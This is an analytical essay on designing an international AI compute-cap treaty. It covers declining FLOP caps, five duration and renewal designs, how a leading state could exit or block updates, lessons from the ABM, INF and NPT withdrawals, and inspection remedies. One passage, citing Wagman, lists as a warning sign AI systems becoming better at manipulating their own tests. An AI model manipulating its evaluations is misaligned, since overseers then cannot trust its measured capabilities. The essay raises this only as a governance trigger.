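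An AI treaty could lower its cap by a factor of three each year unless the parties voted to stop. If the United States and China could each veto a decision to stop, neither could halt the cuts without the other's consent. The same kind of reverse veto kept sanctions on Iraq in place. The table shows the cap under a schedule starting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The last three columns give the computation that would have achieved the same capability at signing, for three rates of algorithmic progress.

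| Years after signing | Cap (FLOP) | Equivalent at signing, twofold progress | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²² | 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

If progress is threefold a year, the schedule keeps the cap exactly as strict as it was at the start. At twofold, the cap is almost eight times stricter after five years than the parties intended, which gives them a reason to pause the cuts. At tenfold, it is about 400 times looser, compared with 100,000 times for a cap that never changed. A schedule therefore works best as the fallback for years when the parties cannot agree, with corrections whenever the measurements improve.

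One approach governments are exploring at the IMO would start with gradual cuts and make them steeper later. That schedule is easier to agree to because today's governments bear little of the cost. For an AI cap, it would let algorithmic progress outpace the cuts in the first years, when the parties are still learning how fast that progress is.

No schedule of cuts can continue forever, because inspectors must be able to detect a run that breaks the cap. By the fifth year, the cap in the table would be below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require reports. Sixteen H100s, which their draft would leave unmonitored, could reach that cap in about three days. The parties would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, down to equipment that universities and ordinary companies use, or stop the cuts at the lowest level they could verify. Once the cuts stopped, they would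 have to rely on other limits, such as restrictions on research into more efficient training.

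## How each design fares when a leading AI state wants out

A scheduled cut takes effect when governments do nothing, but a powerful government that dislikes the cuts will look for a way round them. Suppose that ten states, including the United States and China, bring a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP into force on 1 January 2028. On 1 July 2031, halfway through the fourth year, the government that leads in AI decides that it no longer wants the cap. It would prefer to avoid the blame for ending the agreement, but will accept it if necessary. The agreement could have any of five designs:

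- **A:** a five-year term, which the parties can extend only by unanimous consent
- **B:** the same term, which a majority of the parties can extend
- **C:** a five-year term that rolls over automatically unless a majority votes to end it
- **D:** indefinite duration, with consensus for any change to the cap
- **E:** indefinite duration, with a cap that falls threefold every year unless the parties agree otherwise

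To isolate the effect of duration, assume that all five designs have the same withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave on twelve months' notice if it states the extraordinary events behind its decision. The leader, taken here to be the United States because it is ahead today, could therefore leave by 1 July 2032 under any design.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7%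 ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

The gap between the leading US and Chinese models may have widened this autumn. Claude Fable 5 scored 163 on Epoch AI's capability index and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 158, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Epoch AI calculated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point gap equals about four months of progress. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Unless a newer Chinese model has beaten Kimi K3, the gap is now 16 points, or about fourteen months.

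Chinese developers also face delays. Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. Seven months is still a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could be twice as high.

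All these figures describe a race, and a cap would change them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain through American models and smuggled chips.

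Under an equal cap, an advantage in chips would matter little until the cap ended, and then it would matter a great deal. About 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If developers in each country could use all of it, the Americans could train a model with seven times as much computation in the same time. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that lead equals more than a year of progress. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but it shows why an American government might expect to win a race that restarted on a known date.

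### Exit by non-renewal

Under design A, the United States only has to withhold its consent to renewal until the term ends on 31 December 2032, without giving a reason. It could attend the renewal talks and object to each draft, so the other nine states might not learn of its decision until the last day. The cap, the reporting duties and the inspections would then end, even though no state had broken or left the agreement.

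In this scenario, withdrawing is faster than letting the agreement expire. Notice on 1 July 2031 would free the United States six months before the term ended, so the government would withdraw if it were in a hurry. Otherwise it would let the term run out and avoid having to explain itself. If it decided to leave during the last year of the term, letting the agreement expire would be faster as well as easier. A decision made at a random time would fall in that last year 20% of the time under a five-year term and 50% of the time under a two-year term.

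The United States could also use the deadline to loosen the limits without ending them. It could offer to extend the term if the others raised the cap or weakened the inspections, much as Russia offered to keep the North Korea panel in return for an end date on the sanctions.

If the leading state had used the meantime to prepare, on 1 January 2033 it could start a training run far above the old cap. A rival that had expected the talks to succeed would only then begin to prepare. At the construction times Finke cites, the rival would need four to twelve months to build a comparable data centre, and it would also have to close the existing gap.

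### Outvoting the leader

Under design B, six of the ten parties can extend the term for everyone, including the United States, which accepted this rule when it joined. The United States can still stop the extension by keeping four other parties from voting for it, which would leave only five votes. It could pressure them, as it did in 2025 with governments that supported a carbon price for ships.

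Design C makes that pressure less effective. The agreement continues on 1 January 2033 unless six parties vote to end it, so a government that skips the vote out of fear helps keep the cap in place. The United States would have to persuade five others to vote openly to end it.

The effect of either rule depends heavily on who the parties are. Finke assumes an agreement between the members of NATO and China. American allies would hold nearly all the votes, so the United States might persuade a majority to let the agreement end, while China would have almost no chance of doing so. China would probably refuse to join on those terms or demand a veto.

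If the United States lost the vote, it would have to comply or withdraw. If it withdrew, the other parties would have twelve months' warning, and China would probably leave as well.

If China waited six months to give its own notice, it would remain capped for six months after the United States was free, which could nearly double a seven-month gap. Negotiators can prevent this by letting any party leave on the same day as the first one to give notice. Without that rule, every government has a reason to give notice at the first rumour that another might.

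### Exit by blocking updates

An indefinite treaty doesn't need to be extended, so under design D the leader can veto changes to the cap instead. Suppose the parties have lowered the cap regularly, so that in July 2031 it still limits developers to what 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve at signing. The United States then vetoes every further cut. The table shows how long it would take a developer who obeyed the cap to match what 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the Grok 4 run, would have achieved at signing.

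| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the cap is 500 times looser |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years |
| 50-fold | 1.6 years |

Blocking takes longer than withdrawing, but it requires no notice and no statement of extraordinary events. The United States would also keep its vote, its inspectors in China and its chips, which it would have to give up under the withdrawal terms that Scher and colleagues propose. It could defend each veto as a technical disagreement, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely. The other parties would gradually recognise the pattern, but they could not tell from any single veto that the United States had decided to abandon the limits.

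Blocking loosens the cap equally for every party and favours the country with the best training methods, whereas a lapse favours the country with the most chips. An American government relying on its advantage in chips might therefore prefer withdrawal. A Chinese government with few chips but good methods would have more to gain from blocking, so negotiators should not assume that only the leader would try it.

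The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let a member weaken the agreement from within. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, and its decisions require consensus. If the first Director-General took office when the agreement came into force, the term would end in December 2031, and the United States could refuse to agree on a successor. Nobody could then order an emergency cut to the cap. The Council must also adopt the budget, which its members pay for, and approve challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another party suspects, so the United States could block both. Drafters could limit the damage by keeping the Director-General in office until the Council agrees on a replacement, continuing last year's budget and letting any one member order a challenge inspection.

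The same draft also gives China a strong reply if the United States vetoes a lower cap. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so China could refuse to approve any American run above 10²². The United States would probably do the same to China, and the effective cap for both would fall a hundredfold. That would offset about two years of progress at tenfold a year, or about four years at threefold. Versions of design D that let developers train freely up to the cap would not have this protection.

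The United States could also ask for exemptions. The draft lets the technical body authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, again subject to a veto. This is a legitimate option for a government that finds the cap too strict, as long as the exemptions are not used to train general-purpose systems.

### When the cap tightens by default

Under design E, the United States could pause the cuts only with every party's agreement, and China could refuse. By July 2031 the cap would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and it would fall again on 1 January 2032. The United States would have to keep obeying a shrinking limit, break it, or give notice of withdrawal and explain why.

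This removes the option to leave quietly, but it could make open withdrawal more likely. A government that might have tolerated an outdated cap for years under design D would have to decide within months whether to accept another cut. The risk is greatest if the cuts outpace algorithmic progress. A rule that skips the next cut when the technical body finds that progress has slowed would give the government a reason to stay.

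Under all five designs, the United States could also announce that it was suspending its participation. Russia did this with New START in 2023, as Finke notes, and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The treaty has no suspension clause. Russia said it would keep to the warhead limits, but it stopped exchanging data and did not admit inspectors. A government could likewise claim to be observing an AI cap while closing its data centres to inspection, and the other parties could not check the claim.

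The table compares the five designs. "Withdrawal" means leaving on twelve months' notice with a statement of reasons.

| Design | What the leader must do | Must it give a reason? | Warning for the others | What stays in force | Getting free without leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: term, unanimous extension | Withhold consent | No | None required | Nothing after December 2032 | Non-renewal, or a looser cap as the price of consent |
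| B: term, majority extension | Keep four others from voting for extension, or withdraw | Only to withdraw | Until the vote, or 12 months | Everything, if six vote to extend | Pressure on four others |
| C: rollover unless a majority ends it | Win five other votes, or withdraw | Only to withdraw | Until the vote, or 12 months | Everything, unless six vote to end it | Persuading five others to end it |
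| D: indefinite, consensus on changes | Withdraw | Yes | 12 months | The agreement among the other nine | Vetoing updates until the cap no longer binds |
| E: indefinite, tightening by default | Withdraw | Yes | 12 months | The agreement among the other nine, with a falling cap | Persuading every party to stop the cuts |

### Does a right to withdraw make duration irrelevant?

If any party can leave on twelve months' notice, the duration clause may hardly matter, because a state that wants to leave will do so. Three withdrawals from treaties of unlimited duration provide a test of this.

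On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and six months later it left, as the treaty allowed. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", according to Finke. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two governments kept negotiating and in May 2002 signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads.

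The United States faced few immediate consequences for withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force. In 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences. Russia might have built them anyway, so it is unclear how much the withdrawal contributed.

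The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and President Trump said in October 2018 that the United States would leave. In December it gave Russia sixty days to comply. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. NATO governments supported the United States and blamed Russia, so the withdrawal did little harm to American relations with allies.

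The INF Treaty's six-month notice period constrained the parties much less than its text required. The United States suspended its obligations on the day the period began, and Russia immediately did the same. In March the Pentagon said it would start making components for prohibited missiles, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended. Both governments spent the notice period preparing for the end of the limits, and no further talks came close to saving them.

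North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty twice. In March 1993 it began the required three-month notice period, and the United States used the time to open talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, having already expelled the inspectors, it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Finke reports that North Korea blamed American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

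When North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the other parties had no time to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency referred the case to the Security Council that February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Severe sanctions followed, but North Korea still has its weapons.

The sceptic is right that no clause stopped a determined government. Of the four withdrawal notices, only the 1993 notice led a state to reconsider. The two American cases also weaken Finke's hope that reputation would hold the great powers to an AI agreement, since the United States suffered few consequences in either. Requiring states to cite extraordinary events did not help much, because no judge decided whether the events were extraordinary.

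But the objection applies only to governments that are willing to leave openly. The United States disliked the limits on missile defence long before 2001. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop space-based defences, announced a looser interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty instead of leaving it. Congress resisted, and the treaty lasted another seventeen years. If the treaty had needed both governments' consent every five years from October 1972, the administration could have let it lapse in 1987. Nobody can know whether it would have, but it was unhappy enough to look for a way round the treaty and unwilling to announce that it was leaving.

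Notice may be more useful under an AI cap than it was in these cases, provided the parties keep observing the cap until the notice period ends. Missile defences took years to build, so six months' warning made little difference. A developer with enough chips could start a previously forbidden training run the day the cap stopped applying and finish it within months. Twelve months' warning would let a rival build a large data centre before that day, whereas if a fixed term lapsed, the rival might have only the length of the run in which to respond. The INF case suggests that inspectors should confirm compliance throughout the notice period and that the treaty should expressly forbid suspension during it.

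### What an end date can achieve

The scenario is biased against fixed terms because it begins after the leader has signed, and a wary leader might never accept design D or E. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a 60% chance of signing a five-year agreement and that each renewal has a 50% chance. Once signed, the agreement would last ten years on average, so its expected duration at the time of negotiation is six years. Suppose an indefinite agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, so it would last twenty years on average once signed. If the leader has only a 20% chance of signing it, its expected duration is four years. The indefinite agreement has a longer expected duration only if the chance of signing it is above 30%.

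Nobody has measured these chances, and the most important ones concern two governments. Meyer argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a rising state wants easy exit, which suggests that the difference could be large. He also uses this argument to explain why agreements among many states tend to be easier to leave than agreements between two. With more parties, negotiators are more likely to need the signature of a state that expects to gain power.

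A withdrawal clause already provides some of this reassurance. In the scenario, it lets the leader out six months before the five-year term would end. A government that accepts the right to withdraw but still insists on an end date may mainly want to leave without saying so, which is what the other parties have most reason to refuse. It may also have domestic reasons. A legislature may approve a temporary experiment more readily than a permanent restriction, and a US president who doubts that two-thirds of the Senate would vote for a treaty may prefer a short-term executive agreement. Either of these domestic reasons could make an end date worth accepting despite its drawbacks.

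The better argument is that design A protects against mistaken limits. Suppose that by 2031 researchers had shown that larger models were safe. Design A would release everyone within eighteen months, even if China preferred to hold American companies back. Under design D, China could veto a higher cap indefinitely, and under design E the cap would keep falling. With either design, the United States could escape the limits only by withdrawing.

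Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes another way to avoid permanent limits. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a growing share of AI research or becoming better at manipulating its own tests. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Limits that applied only when necessary would have less need for an end date. But the leading state could dispute whether a sign had appeared, so a veto over that finding would work much like a veto over updates. Wagman accepts that verification would be imperfect, and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the sensible choice.

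### Remedies for a treaty with an end date

Extending the agreement early protects it better than starting talks early. Under design A, if the parties had agreed in December 2030 to a five-year extension, the cap would run until the end of 2037. When the United States changed its mind seven months later, it could no longer leave simply by letting the cap expire at the end of 2032. The parties could also add one year every January, starting in 2029, so that five years always remained. A government that refused in January 2032 would still be bound until the end of 2035. But neither method would bind a government that could withdraw on twelve months' notice, so the withdrawal clause would also have to be stricter. Early talks that end without a decision could do harm, because they show every party that renewal is in doubt and give it more time to prepare for the cap to end.

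A simpler remedy is the rule in the China-Russia treaty, which renews automatically unless a party objects in writing a year before the term ends. The leading state could still end the cap, but the others would get as much warning as they would from a withdrawal.

Some obligations can outlast the term. Finke notes that under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could raise its cap in steps after the term expired, for example tenfold every six months. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take eighteen months to reach 10²⁷. A country with a large stock of chips would gain less by preparing for the day the term expired, and a developer that skipped a step would still be breaking a rule. But in the INF case, both governments dropped their obligations as soon as they had decided the treaty was over. Raising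 the cap gradually would slow a leader that still wanted to look law-abiding, but would probably fail with any other.

Short extensions help only if the original text makes them automatic, as the failed thirty-day extension for the Syria investigators showed. One automatic six-month extension would prevent a lapse caused by slow talks or a change of government. At tenfold progress a year, an unchanged cap would become about three times looser in those six months, so the extension should also lower the cap. A long series of extensions would be worse than a single one, because each deadline would give the leading state another chance to demand concessions and the other states another reason to prepare for a race.

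Inspections with their own, longer term would help most in this scenario. In arms control, inspections have ended with the treaty or even before it. When START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, expired in December 2009, American and Russian inspections stopped for fourteen months until New START came into force. The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001, so when the two governments later argued for years about a Russian missile, no inspectors could examine it. North Korea had a separate inspection agreement, but its terms kept it in force only while the country belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so North Korea treated both as finished in 2003.

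An AI cap could have a five-year term, while a second agreement with no end date and its own withdrawal clause kept the register of chips and the right to visit data centres. If the United States let the cap lapse, American and Chinese inspectors could still see chips moving into large training runs in each other's countries. This gives the leader a reason to stay in the second agreement, because it too would want to know how quickly its rival was catching up.

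One drawback, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that verification could leak sensitive information. A government in a race would care about this more than one under a cap. It might therefore leave the inspection agreement as well, but it would have to give notice, which would warn the others before the inspectors left.
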